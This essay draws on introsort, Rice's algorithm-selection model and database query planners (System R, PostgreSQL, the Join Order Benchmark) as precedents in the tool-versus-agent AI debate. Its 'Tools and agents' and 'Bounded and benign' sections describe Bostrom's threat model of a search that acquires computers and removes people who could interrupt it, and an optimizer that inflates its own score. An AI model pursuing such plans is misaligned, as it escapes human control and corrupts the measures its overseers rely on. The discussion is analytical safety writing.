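# Query planners, just-in-time compilers and solver portfolios as precedents for AI that directs its own computation

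## What does it mean for a program to choose its own computation?

Most problems people give to computers can be solved correctly by more than one method, and the methods differ in how much time and memory they use. A program chooses its own computation when it picks among such methods as it runs, without consulting the person who wants the answer. Ordinary software has done this for decades. A database's query planner picks the steps for answering a query. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler decides which parts of a running program to turn into machine code, and a solver portfolio combines several solvers with a rule for choosing among them. A program's option set is the set of computations it can choose from, and its optimizer is the part that chooses.

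Some writers hold that an AI that only computes and reports answers (a tool AI) is much safer than one that carries out actions itself (an agent AI). Others reply that a really capable tool would have to manage its own internal search, and that this would make it behave more like an agent. Query planners, just-in-time compilers and solver portfolios already manage their own computation in a small way, so their record is evidence in this dispute. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar they are to such an AI.

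### Introsort

The smallest clear case is a sorting routine. Quicksort, which is commonly used to sort lists in memory, picks one element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, and repeats the procedure on each side. When the pivots fall near the middle, the pieces halve at every level, so a list of N elements needs about log₂ N levels, each taking about N steps. When the pivots keep falling near one end, each level removes only an element or two, so the number of levels grows in proportion to N and the running time in proportion to N². Heapsort never takes longer than some multiple of N log N, but it is slower than quicksort on most lists.

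In *Introspective Sorting and Selection Algorithms* (1997), David Musser estimated that heapsort takes 2 to 5 times as long as quicksort on most inputs, and he proposed a way to avoid always using it. His introsort (short for "introspective sort") starts with quicksort and sets a counter to 2⌊log₂ N⌋, where N is the number of items to sort. It lowers the counter by one at each level of recursion, and if the counter reaches zero, it switches to heapsort for the piece it is sorting. Musser described the routine as "aware" of its depth, in quotation marks, and this awareness consists of the counter alone.

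For a list of 1,000,000 elements, introsort's recursion limit is 38 levels, which is twice the base-2 logarithm of the list's length (about 19.93) after rounding it down to 19. Perfect halving would need about 20 levels, and on most lists introsort behaves almost exactly like quicksort. On random lists of 1,024,000 elements, Musser counted about 145 million operations each for introsort and quicksort, compared with 616 million for heapsort.

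The limit is useful on unusual lists. Musser described "median-of-3 killers", lists on which a standard rule for picking pivots (take the median of the first, middle and last elements) works badly. Each partition of a killer list removes only two elements and leaves a shorter killer list. With a million elements, quicksort needs 250,000 partitions to get through the first half, which works out to roughly 190 billion element inspections. Introsort makes 38 partitions, which remove 76 elements, and then uses heapsort on the other 999,924. On a killer list of 100,000 elements, where the limit is 32, Musser timed introsort at 0.83 seconds and quicksort at 172 seconds on a 70 MHz processor.

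A short proof shows that introsort never takes quadratic time. Partitioning takes at most about N steps per level, and the limit allows at most 2 log₂ N levels. Heapsort is called on separate pieces of the list, whose lengths n₁, n₂ and so on add up to at most N. A call on a piece of length nᵢ takes at most c·nᵢ·log₂ nᵢ steps for some constant c, which is at most c·nᵢ·log₂ N, so all the calls together take at most c·N·log₂ N steps. Partitioning and heapsort therefore each take at most a constant multiple of N log N steps. The proof does not depend on switching being a good idea, so the bound would still hold if introsort switched at random moments before the limit, though it would be slower on average.

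Introsort sometimes switches to heapsort when quicksort would have finished sooner. Musser built lists that cause this, which he called "two-faced". They start like a killer list, which makes introsort reach its limit, but are random after that. He reported that the losses on these lists are never as large as the gains on killer lists. The factor of 2 in the limit was chosen only because it worked well in trials. A much smaller factor would send too many harmless lists to heapsort.

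The cap limits memory use as well as time, since each level of recursion can use stack space. Kansas State University's *Hybrid Sorting Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, points out that C# arrays hold fewer than 2³¹ elements, so the cap is always below 62 and a programmer could use a constant instead.

### Rice's model

John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, had described the general problem two decades earlier. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a technical report that came out in print the following year, broke it into five parts:

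- a space of problems, from which a particular problem x comes;
- features f(x), the facts about x that the program measures before it chooses;
- a space of algorithms, from which it chooses an algorithm A;
- a performance measure p(A, x), which scores A on x by running time, accuracy or whatever else the user cares about;
- a selection mapping S, which takes the features to an algorithm, so that the program runs S(f(x)) on x.

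Algorithm selection is the task of finding a mapping S that makes p(S(f(x)), x) as good as possible across the expected problems. S usually doesn't pick the best algorithm for every x, because it depends on x only through f(x). Two problems with identical features get the same algorithm even if they need different ones. Introsort's feature, for example, is a single bit that records whether the recursion depth has reached the limit. The bit has the same value for a killer list as for a two-faced one, though heapsort suits the first and quicksort the second. Better features would separate them, but measuring features takes time, and a sorting routine has little to spare.

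In the simplest reading of S(f(x)), the program looks at the problem, chooses, and then computes. Introsort doesn't quite fit this reading, because it can measure its feature only by running quicksort for a while. Similarly, adaptive quadrature, one of Rice's own cases, uses what it has computed so far to decide where to compute next. To find the area under a curve, the routine estimates the area over an interval, estimates the error of that estimate, and splits the interval in two if the error looks too large. It ends up with more sample points where the curve is rough than where it is smooth.

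Rice's scheme also assumes that someone has chosen the performance measure p before the search for a good selection rule S begins. It doesn't cover a selection rule that could raise its score by changing p, and most of the worry about AI systems that manage their own search concerns roughly this possibility.

### Tools and agents

The case for tool AI comes from a charity evaluation. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, assessed an institute that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps. As he understood it, the program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver may follow, change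 or ignore.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent using two instruction sets. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarizes the calculation for a human reader, while the agent executes A. Programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought that most or all modern software allows this. He was less sure that the two steps must be separable for intelligence in general, and offered that claim as an intuition.

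Two of his replies to objections bear on programs that manage their own computation. One objection was that a tool might do something dangerous to get better data. He answered that the tool takes D as fixed. It might have a small, predetermined set of safe ways to fetch more data, and otherwise it would report that more data would help and explain why. Another objection was that a self-improving AI must become an agent. He answered that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds. This limit is similar to Musser's 38, though it applies to a far more powerful process.

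Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by how a program acts on the world, and he did not address what happens inside the first step, where the program calculates the best action. Ordinary software complicates the distinction there. Introsort works out which algorithm to run next and then runs it. A database scores its query plans and then executes the winner, usually without anyone reviewing the choice. Taken literally, the agent's instructions to calculate the best action and then execute it describe the inside of both programs, even though anyone would call each program as a whole a tool. This does not refute Karnofsky, who was writing about whole applications, but it does mean that a program without the final "execute" step can still execute many smaller choices internally.

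In *Superintelligence* (2014, pp. 152–153 and 158), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that software could become dangerous by carrying out its own plan for finding a solution. He starts from a programmer who specifies only what counts as success and leaves the software to search for a solution. If the search methods are sophisticated enough, they may include methods for managing the search itself, and the machine "may begin to seem less like a mere tool and more like an agent". The software might first plan where to look first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It would judge such plans by an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution in the time allowed. A plan that begins by acquiring more computers and removing people who might interrupt the work could score well. Carrying it out could be catastrophic, even though nobody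 had asked the software to act in the world. Gwern Branwen quotes these passages at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

The catastrophe Bostrom describes requires that the software's options include plans that reach beyond the computation, that it represent its surroundings well enough to find those plans, and that its criterion favour them. Bostrom says that software would find such plans only if its abilities were sufficiently high. Introsort has only two options and cannot choose to acquire a faster computer, so years of well-behaved sorting would not count against his argument. But he also remarks that rudimentary forms of the approach are already in wide use, which puts existing software at the low end of a scale with his catastrophe at the top. Existing software can at least show whether managing a search causes trouble when the options are narrow, and what kind of trouble.

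Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 16* (2014), one week's post in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, drew a comment from someone who used general-purpose constraint solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of conditions. The commenter was fairly sure that no agent would emerge during such a search, since a user who pauses the solver can tell exactly what its next steps will be, even if the final result is impossible to guess. The commenter was less confident about search processes that nobody can read in this way, such as neural networks.

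Bostrom argued that a tool might turn into something like an agent by accident. Gwern makes the stronger claim that people will make their tools more like agents on purpose, because the tools then work better. His economic argument is that an AI that acts does not have to wait for a human to approve each step. His computational argument is that an algorithm that can choose which data to use, and how long to work on them, will do better than one that treats every input alike. He regards each such choice as an action.

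He gives examples at every scale. Attention mechanisms in neural networks spend more computation on the parts of an input that matter. Networks with adaptive computation choose how many times to process a problem before answering. In queueing theory, when customers join the shorter of two randomly chosen lines instead of a single line at random, the expected longest delay falls from the order of log n / log log n to the order of log log n. The second option provides nearly all the benefit, which fits Musser's experience with an option set of two.

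One of Gwern's examples is closely related to Rice's work on adaptive quadrature. A neural ODE is a network that defines a differential equation, and a standard numerical solver computes the output by stepping along the solution, adapting its steps to reach a target accuracy. Gwern writes that the solver "can be considered a kind of agent as well". Quadrature, or finding the area under a curve, is the simplest case of solving a differential equation, in which the rate of change does not depend on the solution. If an adaptive solver is a kind of agent, then so is adaptive quadrature, which numerical libraries have included for about half a century.

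Gwern also reproduces a list by Jeff Dean of Google Brain of places in computer systems where learned rules could replace hand-written ones. Dean says they could be used "Anywhere We're Using Heuristics To Make a Decision!" He names instruction scheduling and register allocation in compilers, window sizes in network connections, and process scheduling and file prefetching in operating systems. He also includes the many numerical settings that users can change but usually leave at their defaults. The list covers a good deal of the software in which a fixed rule already chooses the computation. With Dean's change, this software would still make many of the same decisions, but it would use learned rules to make them.

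Gwern claims that choice improves computation and that it makes a program more agent-like. The first claim is well supported, and introsort alone is a fair demonstration, with a gain of more than 200 times on a killer list and almost no loss on a random one. The second depends on the meaning of "agent". If an agent is anything that selects its next step based on results so far, the claim is true by definition and gives no particular cause for alarm. Bostrom's agent is a system that pursues an aim through the world outside it, and a step-size rule is far from that. Gwern connects the two meanings through his view that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers, and that an algorithm can do more the more of those layers it controls. He may well be right, but that leaves open whether a program that controls the inner layers has any tendency to try to control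 the outer ones, or whether people have to give it control of them one at a time.

Karnofsky and Gwern both use Google Maps as an example. Gwern replies that the service does have something to maximize, namely traffic and advertising revenue. He writes that Google surely tests variations on its users all the time, and that the routes it displays change conditions on the roads it then measures. He suggests calling it a "secret agent". On this view, displaying a route, the step Karnofsky relied on for safety, is itself an action whenever enough drivers follow the route.

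### Bounded and benign

Much of the disagreement is over one word. Two narrower terms, "bounded" and "benign", are easier to check against the record. An optimizer is bounded if its use of time, memory or machinery stays within a limit it cannot change. It is benign if it changes only the resources a computation uses, without changing the answer or doing harm outside the computation. Whether a system is both depends on the answers to four questions.

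1. Is the answer unchanged? Introsort returns a correctly sorted list whichever algorithm finishes the job. Even here there is a small qualification, because quicksort and heapsort may leave records with equal keys in different orders, so the answer is unchanged only if the user asked for sorted order and nothing more. Adaptive quadrature gives a weaker guarantee. Its choices affect the last digits of the result, and a narrow spike between two sample points can escape it entirely.

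2. Does something outside the optimizer cap its resource use? An instruction to be frugal is not a cap. In the same reading group, a commenter on *Superintelligence 16* described both an AI whose task includes using no more than a given number of megajoules and one whose power supply runs through a circuit breaker. Only the breaker still works if the AI's design is faulty. Introsort's depth limit is humbler, a few lines in the same program, but nothing that the sorting loop decides can raise it.

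3. Are there harmful effects elsewhere? A program can return the right answer within its limits and still make things worse for somebody else. Gwern mentions the case of route finders that give each driver the best route for that driver and so clog the roads for everyone, an instance of what traffic theorists call Braess's paradox.

4. Can the optimizer alter its own score or limits? Introsort has no score, only a counter that goes down. An optimizer that learns from measured performance does have one, and it may find a way to raise the measurement without doing the task any better. Bostrom's imagined search fails this test in a different way. It leaves its criterion alone and acquires more computing power, so that a limit which once held no longer does.

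Whether a program's computation is bounded and whether it is benign are separate questions. A program that stops on time with a wrong result is bounded but not benign. Gwern's discussion of adaptive computation includes the reverse case, in which a network trained only to minimize error spends as much time as it can on every problem. Its answers may be excellent and the process may hurt nobody, but nothing in its training limits how long it runs. The designers fix this by penalizing the network for each extra pass. The right penalty, Gwern notes, depends on the price of the processors and on how much the results are worth to people, and the network cannot work out either from the problem it is given.

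## How does a database choose a plan for a query?

A database's query planner often has millions of plans to choose from, compared with introsort's two algorithms. It usually chooses one before the database has read any rows, by estimating how much work each plan would take. Its choices can only be as good as those estimates, and it has to stop planning before the planning takes more time than it saves.

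### One query, many plans

People usually query a relational database, which stores data in tables, using SQL, a language in which they describe the rows they want and leave the steps for finding them to the system. A company might keep one table of employees, one of departments and one of jobs. To find the names of all clerks who work in Denver, the database has to join the tables, which means matching each employee's row with the rows for that employee's department and job.

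The planner decides how to read each table. It can scan the whole table or use an index, a sorted list of values that points to the rows containing them. An index is fast when the query needs a few rows but slow when it needs most of them, because the rows may lie on scattered pages of the disk.

The database also chooses a method for each join. In a nested-loop join, it goes through one table row by row and looks up each row's matches in the other. In a merge join, it sorts both tables by the shared column and goes through them side by side. In a hash join, it loads one table, preferably the smaller, into a lookup structure in memory and checks each row of the other against it.

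Finally, the planner chooses the order of the joins. All these plans return the same rows, though possibly in a different order if the query doesn't specify one.

The number of join orders grows very fast with the number of tables. In a left-deep plan, every join adds one new table to the result so far. Ten tables have 10! = 3,628,800 left-deep orders. A bushy plan can also join two intermediate results, for example by joining A with B and C with D, then combining the results. Each plan is a binary tree with the tables as its leaves. A tree with n leaves has (2n − 2)!/(n!(n − 1)!) shapes, and there are n! ways to place the tables on the leaves, so there are (2n − 2)!/(n − 1)! trees in all. For ten tables this is 18!/9! = 17,643,225,600, including the left-deep ones.

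These figures cover only the join order. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot slow queries affected by query optimizer timeout*, a support article for its SQL Server database, counts the plans for joining three tables with two indexes each. There are 3 join orders (ignoring which of the first two tables comes first), 9 combinations of join methods and 64 combinations of indexes and ways to read them, which makes 1,728 plans. The general formula for n tables is 2·n!·12ⁿ⁻¹, which gives about 358 million plans for six tables and about 37 quadrillion for ten.

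### How System R estimated costs

Most of the standard method comes from System R, an experimental database that IBM researchers in San Jose began developing in 1975. *Access Path Selection in a Relational Database Management System* (Selinger, Astrahan and colleagues, 1979) describes how System R chose its plans.

System R kept a few statistics on each table, mainly the number of rows and the number of 4-kilobyte pages they occupied. For each index, it recorded the number of distinct values and pages. Any user could refresh these figures with a command. System R did not update them with every change to the data, because users changing the same table would have had to wait for one another.

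The planner used the statistics to give each condition in a query a selectivity factor, F, which is roughly the fraction of rows that should satisfy the condition. These were the main rules:

- For "column = value", F is 1 divided by the number of distinct values if the column has an index, and 1/10 if it has none.
- For "column > value", F depends on where the value lies between the column's lowest and highest values. If the planner cannot work this out, F is 1/3.
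- For two columns that must match, F is 1 divided by the larger of their two counts of distinct values.
- For "A and B", F is F(A) × F(B), and for "A or B" it is F(A) + F(B) − F(A) × F(B).

Selinger and colleagues wrote that their guess of 1/3 has "no significance", except that it is larger than their guess for an equality and smaller than one half. The planner multiplies the sizes of the tables by all the selectivity factors to get the cardinality estimate, the number of rows it expects a step to produce.

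The cost of a plan then follows from a short formula:

cost = page fetches + W × (calls to the storage system)

Each call returns one row, so the number of calls approximates processor work, while the number of page fetches measures disk work. W is an adjustable weight that sets how much calls count relative to page fetches. For looking up a single row through a unique index, the formula gives 1 + 1 + W, for one index page, one data page and one row. For a scan, it gives the number of pages in the table plus W for each row returned.

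For other index lookups, the cost depends on the order in which the database stores the rows on disk. If they are in index order, the planner estimates the cost as F × (index pages + table pages), plus W per row. If they are in some other order and the table is too big for the memory buffer, every row may need its own page fetch, so the estimate becomes F × (index pages + table rows), plus W per row.

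### Building a plan from smaller ones

Estimating the work for every join order separately would take too long. Selinger and colleagues noticed that once the planner has joined some set of tables, the ways to add the next table do not depend on the order in which it joined the earlier ones. The planner can therefore keep only the plan with the least estimated work for each set, a technique called dynamic programming. Ten tables have only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, compared with more than 3.6 million left-deep orders.

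Selinger and colleagues illustrated the search with the query about clerks in Denver, using symbols for the costs. To use numbers instead, suppose that the employee table, EMP, has 10,000 rows on 1,000 pages, stored in department order and spread evenly over 100 departments and 50 jobs. It has separate indexes on department and job, each 50 pages long. The department table, DEPT, has 100 rows on 10 pages and an index on department number. The job table, JOB, has 50 rows on 5 pages, one row for each job title, and separate indexes on job number and title. Suppose also that W is 0.01 and that the database uses only nested-loop joins, which keeps the arithmetic short.

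The planner starts with single tables. Scanning DEPT costs 10.1, to read 10 pages and return an expected 10 departments in Denver. The location column has no index, so F is 1/10. Using the title index to find the clerks' row in JOB costs 2.01. Scanning EMP costs 1,100.

The planner then calculates the cost of joining each pair of tables. If the plan starts with DEPT, it needs 10 lookups in EMP, one for each Denver department. Each lookup fetches a hundredth of the employee records, which are stored together, so it costs (50 + 1,000)/100 + 0.01 × 100 = 11.5. The pair costs 10.1 + 10 × 11.5, or about 125. If the plan starts with JOB, it needs only one lookup, but the records of the 200 clerks are scattered across the table. That lookup costs (50 + 10,000)/50 + 0.01 × 200 = 203, and the pair costs about 205. Starting with EMP is much worse because it requires a separate lookup for each of the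 10,000 employees.

| Tables joined | Order | Expected rows | Estimated cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPT and EMP | DEPT, then EMP | 1,000 | 125 | kept |
| DEPT and EMP | EMP, then DEPT | 1,000 | 21,200 | dropped |
| JOB and EMP | JOB, then EMP | 200 | 205 | kept |
| JOB and EMP | EMP, then JOB | 200 | 21,200 | dropped |
| All three | DEPT, EMP, then JOB | 20 | 2,135 | dropped |
| All three | JOB, EMP, then DEPT | 20 | 607 | chosen |

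The last join costs 2.01 for each row that reaches it, so it is better for 200 rows to reach it than 1,000. A planner that took the lowest-cost join at each step would have started with DEPT and EMP and produced a plan with 3.5 times the total cost.

No plan in the table starts by joining DEPT with JOB. No condition in the query links them, so the join would pair every selected department with every selected job. System R put off such joins for as long as possible because they usually produce enormous results. In this example, the rule keeps the best plan out of the planner's option set, so the planner never estimates its cost. Pairing the one JOB row for clerks with the 10 Denver departments would cost about 12, and looking up the clerks would cost about 10.5 per department, for a total of about 117.

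When merge joins are available, keeping only the lowest-cost plan for each set of tables could also discard a plan that produces rows in a useful order. Reading EMP through its department index has a cost of 1,150, 50 more than a scan, but it returns the rows in department order, ready for a merge join with DEPT. System R therefore also kept the lowest-cost plan for each "interesting" order, meaning one that a later join or the query itself could use.

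Selinger and colleagues reported that planning a two-table join took about as much work as 5 to 20 database retrievals, and that eight-table joins took a few seconds to plan. In their preliminary results, the predicted costs were often inaccurate, but the planner still found the best plan in a large majority of cases. Inaccurate predictions can still lead to the best plan because the planner only needs to rank the plans correctly.

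Current systems work in much the same way. In *Query Optimization Through the Looking Glass*, Leis, Radke and colleagues describe the planner in PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, as fairly traditional. It uses dynamic programming, includes bushy trees, and leaves out plans that join unconnected tables. PostgreSQL has better statistics than System R, including each column's most common values and their frequencies. Its default relative costs are 1 for reading the next page in sequence, 4 for fetching a page out of sequence, and 0.01 for processing a row.

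### Honda and Accord

When a query has two conditions, the planner usually multiplies their selectivity factors. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, an assumption Selinger and colleagues noted when they gave the rule.

A standard example among database researchers is a search for cars with make = Honda and model = Accord. Suppose a table lists 1,000,000 cars, of which one tenth are Hondas and one hundredth are Accords. The planner expects 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1,000 rows. But every Accord is a Honda, so 10,000 rows match. The correct calculation multiplies the share of Hondas by the share of Accords among Hondas (1/10), but the planner has only the share of Accords among all cars.

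An error of this size can change the plan. Suppose the query also needs each car's owner, from a table that takes 10,000 page fetches to scan, or 2 to look up one owner. The planner estimates 1,000 cars, so it expects lookups to take 2,000 fetches and chooses them over a scan. With the actual 10,000 cars, they take 20,000, twice as many as the scan. The query still returns the right answer, so the user can't tell from the result that the plan was poor.

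The estimates tend to be too low. Jaffray (2023), in *Independence and The Futility of Cardinality Estimation*, explains that multiplying underestimates the result when conditions tend to hold together and overestimates it when they tend to exclude each other. People mostly ask for things that go together. He cites a benchmark query for horror, thriller, crime and similar films with keywords such as "murder", "blood" and "gore".

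Better statistics are a partial remedy. Snowflake's *Query Plan Hints in PostgreSQL 19* mentions that users can have PostgreSQL collect statistics on how particular columns are correlated. But Jaffray points out that some correlations appear only after a join and can't be seen in any single table. Leis and colleagues measured errors of several orders of magnitude in commercial systems and found that none of those systems handled such correlations accurately.

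### Knowing when to stop

Even with dynamic programming, planning becomes slow when a query joins many tables. Twenty tables have more than a million subsets, and at some point planning takes longer than running a mediocre plan would.

PostgreSQL deals with this by limiting how many tables it will rearrange together. SQL lets people write joins in an explicit order. The planner merges those joins into one freely ordered list only if the list would have no more than 8 items, a limit controlled by the join_collapse_limit setting. Beyond that, it keeps part of the order in which the query was written. *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of articles on PostgreSQL's settings, says people typically complain that somebody added one more join and the query "fell over". This tends to happen when other software generates the query and nobody is counting the joins.

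At a second threshold, 12 items, PostgreSQL switches to a genetic search. The method came from an institute in Freiberg, Germany, whose software for maintaining a power grid produced queries with too many joins for the ordinary planner. The search represents each join order as a string, so that 4-1-3-2 means joining tables 4 and 1, then adding 3, then 2. It keeps a population of these strings and combines those with low estimated costs to make new ones, for a fixed number of generations. Because it tries only some of the possible orders, it may miss the best one. PostgreSQL's developers accept this because, with many tables, an exhaustive search often takes more time than a better plan would save.

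The two thresholds can interfere with each other. If an administrator raises the limit of 8 to 12 or more to get better plans, queries that used to get an exhaustive search in smaller pieces may go to the genetic search instead. In Postgres Pro's *GEQO plans much slower than standard join plans*, a mailing-list thread from October 2025, a user reported that a test workload ran at 3,400 transactions per second with the limit at 8 and 3,000 with it at 11. At 14, it ran at 2,200 with the genetic search off and only 200 with it on. These are one user's figures for one workload, but even without the genetic search, the extra freedom to reorder joins seems to have slowed the workload overall. *All Your GUCs in a Row* adds that the threshold of 12 was set when planning a 12-table query was hard, and that it often isn't hard on current hardware.

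SQL Server limits planning by the number of tasks the planner performs, rather than the number of tables. After a set number of tasks, currently more than half a million, the planner stops and uses the best plan it has found so far. The database reports this as a "TimeOut", although the limit doesn't measure time. *What Do Optimizer Timeouts Really Mean In SQL Server Query Plans?* lists queries from a client's system that had all "timed out", and the slowest took 61 milliseconds to compile. The planner can also stop when it finds a "good enough" plan. SQLServerCentral generally treats this as a good sign and a time-out as a bad one, but warns that a "good enough" plan can still be poor.

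According to Microsoft, SQL Server may also lower its task limit during planning if it finds a plan that looks quick to run. This saves effort on easy queries, but it makes the limit depend on the same kind of estimates that went wrong in the Honda example. If the planner expects far too few rows, a bad plan looks quick and the search for a better one ends early.

The planner from the database company Actian stops searching once it has spent more time planning than the best plan found so far should take to run, according to Actian's *Optimizer Timeout*. If the estimates are right, the search lasts roughly no longer than the first plan it found would have taken to run. The drawback is that the choice of plan depends on the machine's speed, so the same query could get a different plan when the machine is busy.

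All of these rules limit only the planning, so a planner can stop on schedule and still produce a plan that takes hours to run.

### Reusing plans

A database can also save computation by planning a query once and running the plan many times. System R did this for queries inside application programs. It compiled the chosen plan to machine code and stored it, which spread the planning time over all the later runs.

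The best plan may depend on values that change from run to run. Suppose a program repeatedly searches the table of 1,000,000 cars for a make that the user types in. The table occupies 50,000 pages, has an index on make, and is not stored in order of make. Finding 20 cars of a rare make through the index takes about 20 page fetches. Finding the 100,000 Hondas that way could take about 100,000 fetches, twice as many as scanning the whole table. If the table contains 50 makes and the planner has to choose a plan before the make is supplied, it will estimate 20,000 rows, the average per make, and use the index for every search, including searches for Hondas.

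In PostgreSQL, a program can send a prepared query once and then run it with different values. The database can either make a custom plan for each run, based on that run's values, or reuse a generic plan that doesn't depend on them. By default it chooses between the two automatically, but users can force either one with the plan_cache_mode setting.

Replanning is also risky, because a change in the statistics can give a query a worse plan than it had before. Many administrators prefer a decent plan that stays the same. PostgreSQL's developers long resisted letting users dictate plans, because they thought the planner was usually right and its mistakes were bugs to fix. PostgreSQL 19, which its release notes date to 19 November 2026, includes an extension called pg_plan_advice. Snowflake shows that a user can set the join order, join method and index for a query with this extension.

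### What the planner cannot choose

Every plan that a planner considers must return the rows the user asked for. It cannot answer an easier question instead, such as how many clerks work in Denver according to last week's figures, even though that might be much faster. This requirement also limits how the planner can reorder joins. Some joins keep rows that have no match, and the planner may move these only where algebraic rules guarantee the same result. When a query is too complicated to plan well, Microsoft recommends splitting it into several, with temporary tables to hold the intermediate results, but a person has to do the splitting.

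A query planner also cannot get more hardware. PostgreSQL's planner can propose dividing a query among several worker processes, but administrators set the maximum number. It also assumes that a certain amount of memory is available for caching data, 4 gigabytes by default. The planner uses this figure only in its estimates, and raising it does not reserve any memory. Bostrom imagined a search whose best plan begins with acquiring more computers, but a query planner cannot include such a step, however much it would speed up the query.

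The planner also cannot change the cost formula. People choose the weights, and the planner minimizes the formula whether or not it is sensible. PostgreSQL lets an administrator assign a lower cost to reading scattered pages than to reading pages in sequence, which makes no physical sense, and the planner will choose its plans accordingly. In Rice's terms, someone has fixed the performance measure p in advance, and the planner works with a prediction of it.

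In System R and PostgreSQL, the planner does not compare that prediction with how long the query took. Introsort switches from quicksort to heapsort if the recursion gets too deep, whereas PostgreSQL keeps the join method it has chosen until the query ends. If a query gets a bad plan, it will normally get the same plan next time unless the statistics or settings change. But without this feedback, the planner also has no measured score that it could learn to inflate.

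## How often do query planners choose badly, and what does it cost?

In tests on film data, query planners chose reasonably good plans for most queries and terrible ones for a few. PostgreSQL took at least twice as long as it needed to on about a third of the queries, and more than 100 times as long on about one in twenty. Most of the lost time came from wrong estimates of how many rows each step would produce. A bad plan still returns the right rows, but it delays the person waiting for them and anyone else who needs the same machine.

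### A benchmark built from film data

*How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries on a copy of the Internet Movie Database. The database has 21 tables, the largest with 36 million rows. A typical query asks for the ratings and release dates of all films made by American companies. The queries have 3 to 16 joins each, 8 on average. In their 2025 retrospective, *Still Asking*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues recall that one of them wrote the queries by hand as an undergraduate. They argue that a database has no good reason to run the queries badly, but they don't claim that the queries represent real workloads.

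Older benchmarks used artificial data with evenly spread values and independent columns. Planners assume that data has these properties, so their estimates on these benchmarks were unrealistically accurate. Real data fits these assumptions less well. For example, actors born in Paris are more likely than others to appear in French films.

The researchers loaded the film data into PostgreSQL, HyPer and three unnamed commercial databases. They collected each system's estimate of the number of rows in every intermediate result and counted the true number. They also modified PostgreSQL's planner to accept row counts from outside, so they could give it another system's estimates, or the true counts, and time the plan it chose. PostgreSQL ran all the plans, so differences in running time came almost entirely from the estimates.

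### How the errors grow

For conditions on a single table, the median estimate was almost exact in all five systems. Estimates for joins were much worse, and all five systems were routinely wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. PostgreSQL's estimate was wrong by a factor of 10 or more for 16% of the results with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. The best commercial system did better, at 15%, 25% and 36%.

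The errors grow with each join because they multiply. If a planner underestimates by a factor of 3 at every join, its estimate after six joins is 3⁶ = 729 times too low. Most of the errors on this benchmark were underestimates, and one commercial system frequently estimated a single row for queries with more than two joins.

Better statistics could make PostgreSQL's row estimates worse. Like System R, PostgreSQL estimates the size of a join by dividing by the number of distinct values, which it estimates from a sample. For large tables this number was often far too low, which partly offset the planner's tendency to underestimate join sizes. When Leis and colleagues supplied the exact numbers, the planner divided by larger figures and its row estimates, already too low, fell further.

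The tendency to underestimate may be specific to the film queries, which use only simple filters and one kind of join, and leave out common features such as grouping and subqueries. In the retrospective, Leis and colleagues report that planners tend to overestimate on SQLStorm, a newer benchmark with queries written by language models. Large errors appear on both benchmarks, but the film data alone can't establish whether planners usually underestimate or overestimate.

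How much time an estimation error can waste depends on whether the planner overestimates or underestimates. In the earlier example of finding the owners of cars, the database could scan the whole table of owners, which takes 10,000 page fetches, or look up owners individually, which takes 2 fetches each. If the planner expects too many cars, it scans the table unnecessarily and wastes at most 10,000 fetches. If it expects too few, it looks up the owners one by one, and the waste grows with the number of cars.

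### From wrong estimates to slow queries

A wrong estimate does no harm if the planner would have picked the same plan anyway. To find out how often it does matter, Leis and colleagues compared the running time of each query with its running time when the planner had the true row counts. This table gives the percentage of queries that ran at least twice as slowly, by source of the estimates:

| Source of estimates | 2 to 10 times slower | 10 to 100 times slower | Over 100 times slower |
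|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 25% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| HyPer | 19% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Commercial system A | 14% | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Commercial system B | 15% | 7.1% | 25% |
| Commercial system C | 13% | 7.1% | 5.3% |

These figures can't be used to rank the five products, because each product might have used its own estimates more cautiously than PostgreSQL did. In the retrospective, Leis and colleagues report that roughly 10% of queries failed to finish in a reasonable time with PostgreSQL's estimates. That 10% seems to combine the two slowest groups in the table.

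In most of the queries that did not finish, the planner had estimated very few rows and chosen a nested-loop join without an index, which compares every row of one input with every row of the other. Suppose the planner estimates 1 row from the first input and 100,000 from the second. A nested-loop join would then need 100,000 comparisons and a hash join would process 100,001 rows, so they look about equally good. If 10,000 rows arrive from the first input instead of 1, the nested-loop join needs a billion comparisons, while the hash join processes 110,000 rows.

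PostgreSQL's planner ignores the risk that its cost estimates are too low. Leis and colleagues point out that if it estimates a cost of 1,000,000 for a nested-loop join and 1,000,001 for a hash join, it will always choose the nested-loop join. That choice saves almost nothing if the estimates are right, but can make the query far slower if the nested-loop estimate is too low.

When the researchers banned nested-loop joins without indexes, every query finished and none ran more slowly than before. Some hash joins were still slow because PostgreSQL 9.4 used the estimated row count to set the size of the hash table, which could make it too small. The researchers added a change from the next version that lets the table grow as rows arrive. With both changes, fewer than 4% of the queries took more than twice as long as they did with the true row counts.

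Neither change made the estimates more accurate. The ban stopped the planner from making a dangerous choice, and the other change replaced a prediction with a measurement. This suggests that engineers can improve a planner without improving its predictions.

However, the result depended on the database having few indexes, which covered only the columns that identify each row. When the researchers also indexed the columns that link one table to another, about 40% of the queries took at least twice as long as they did with the true counts. The extra indexes generally made queries faster, but they also gave the planner more plans to choose from, including some excellent ones that it often missed.

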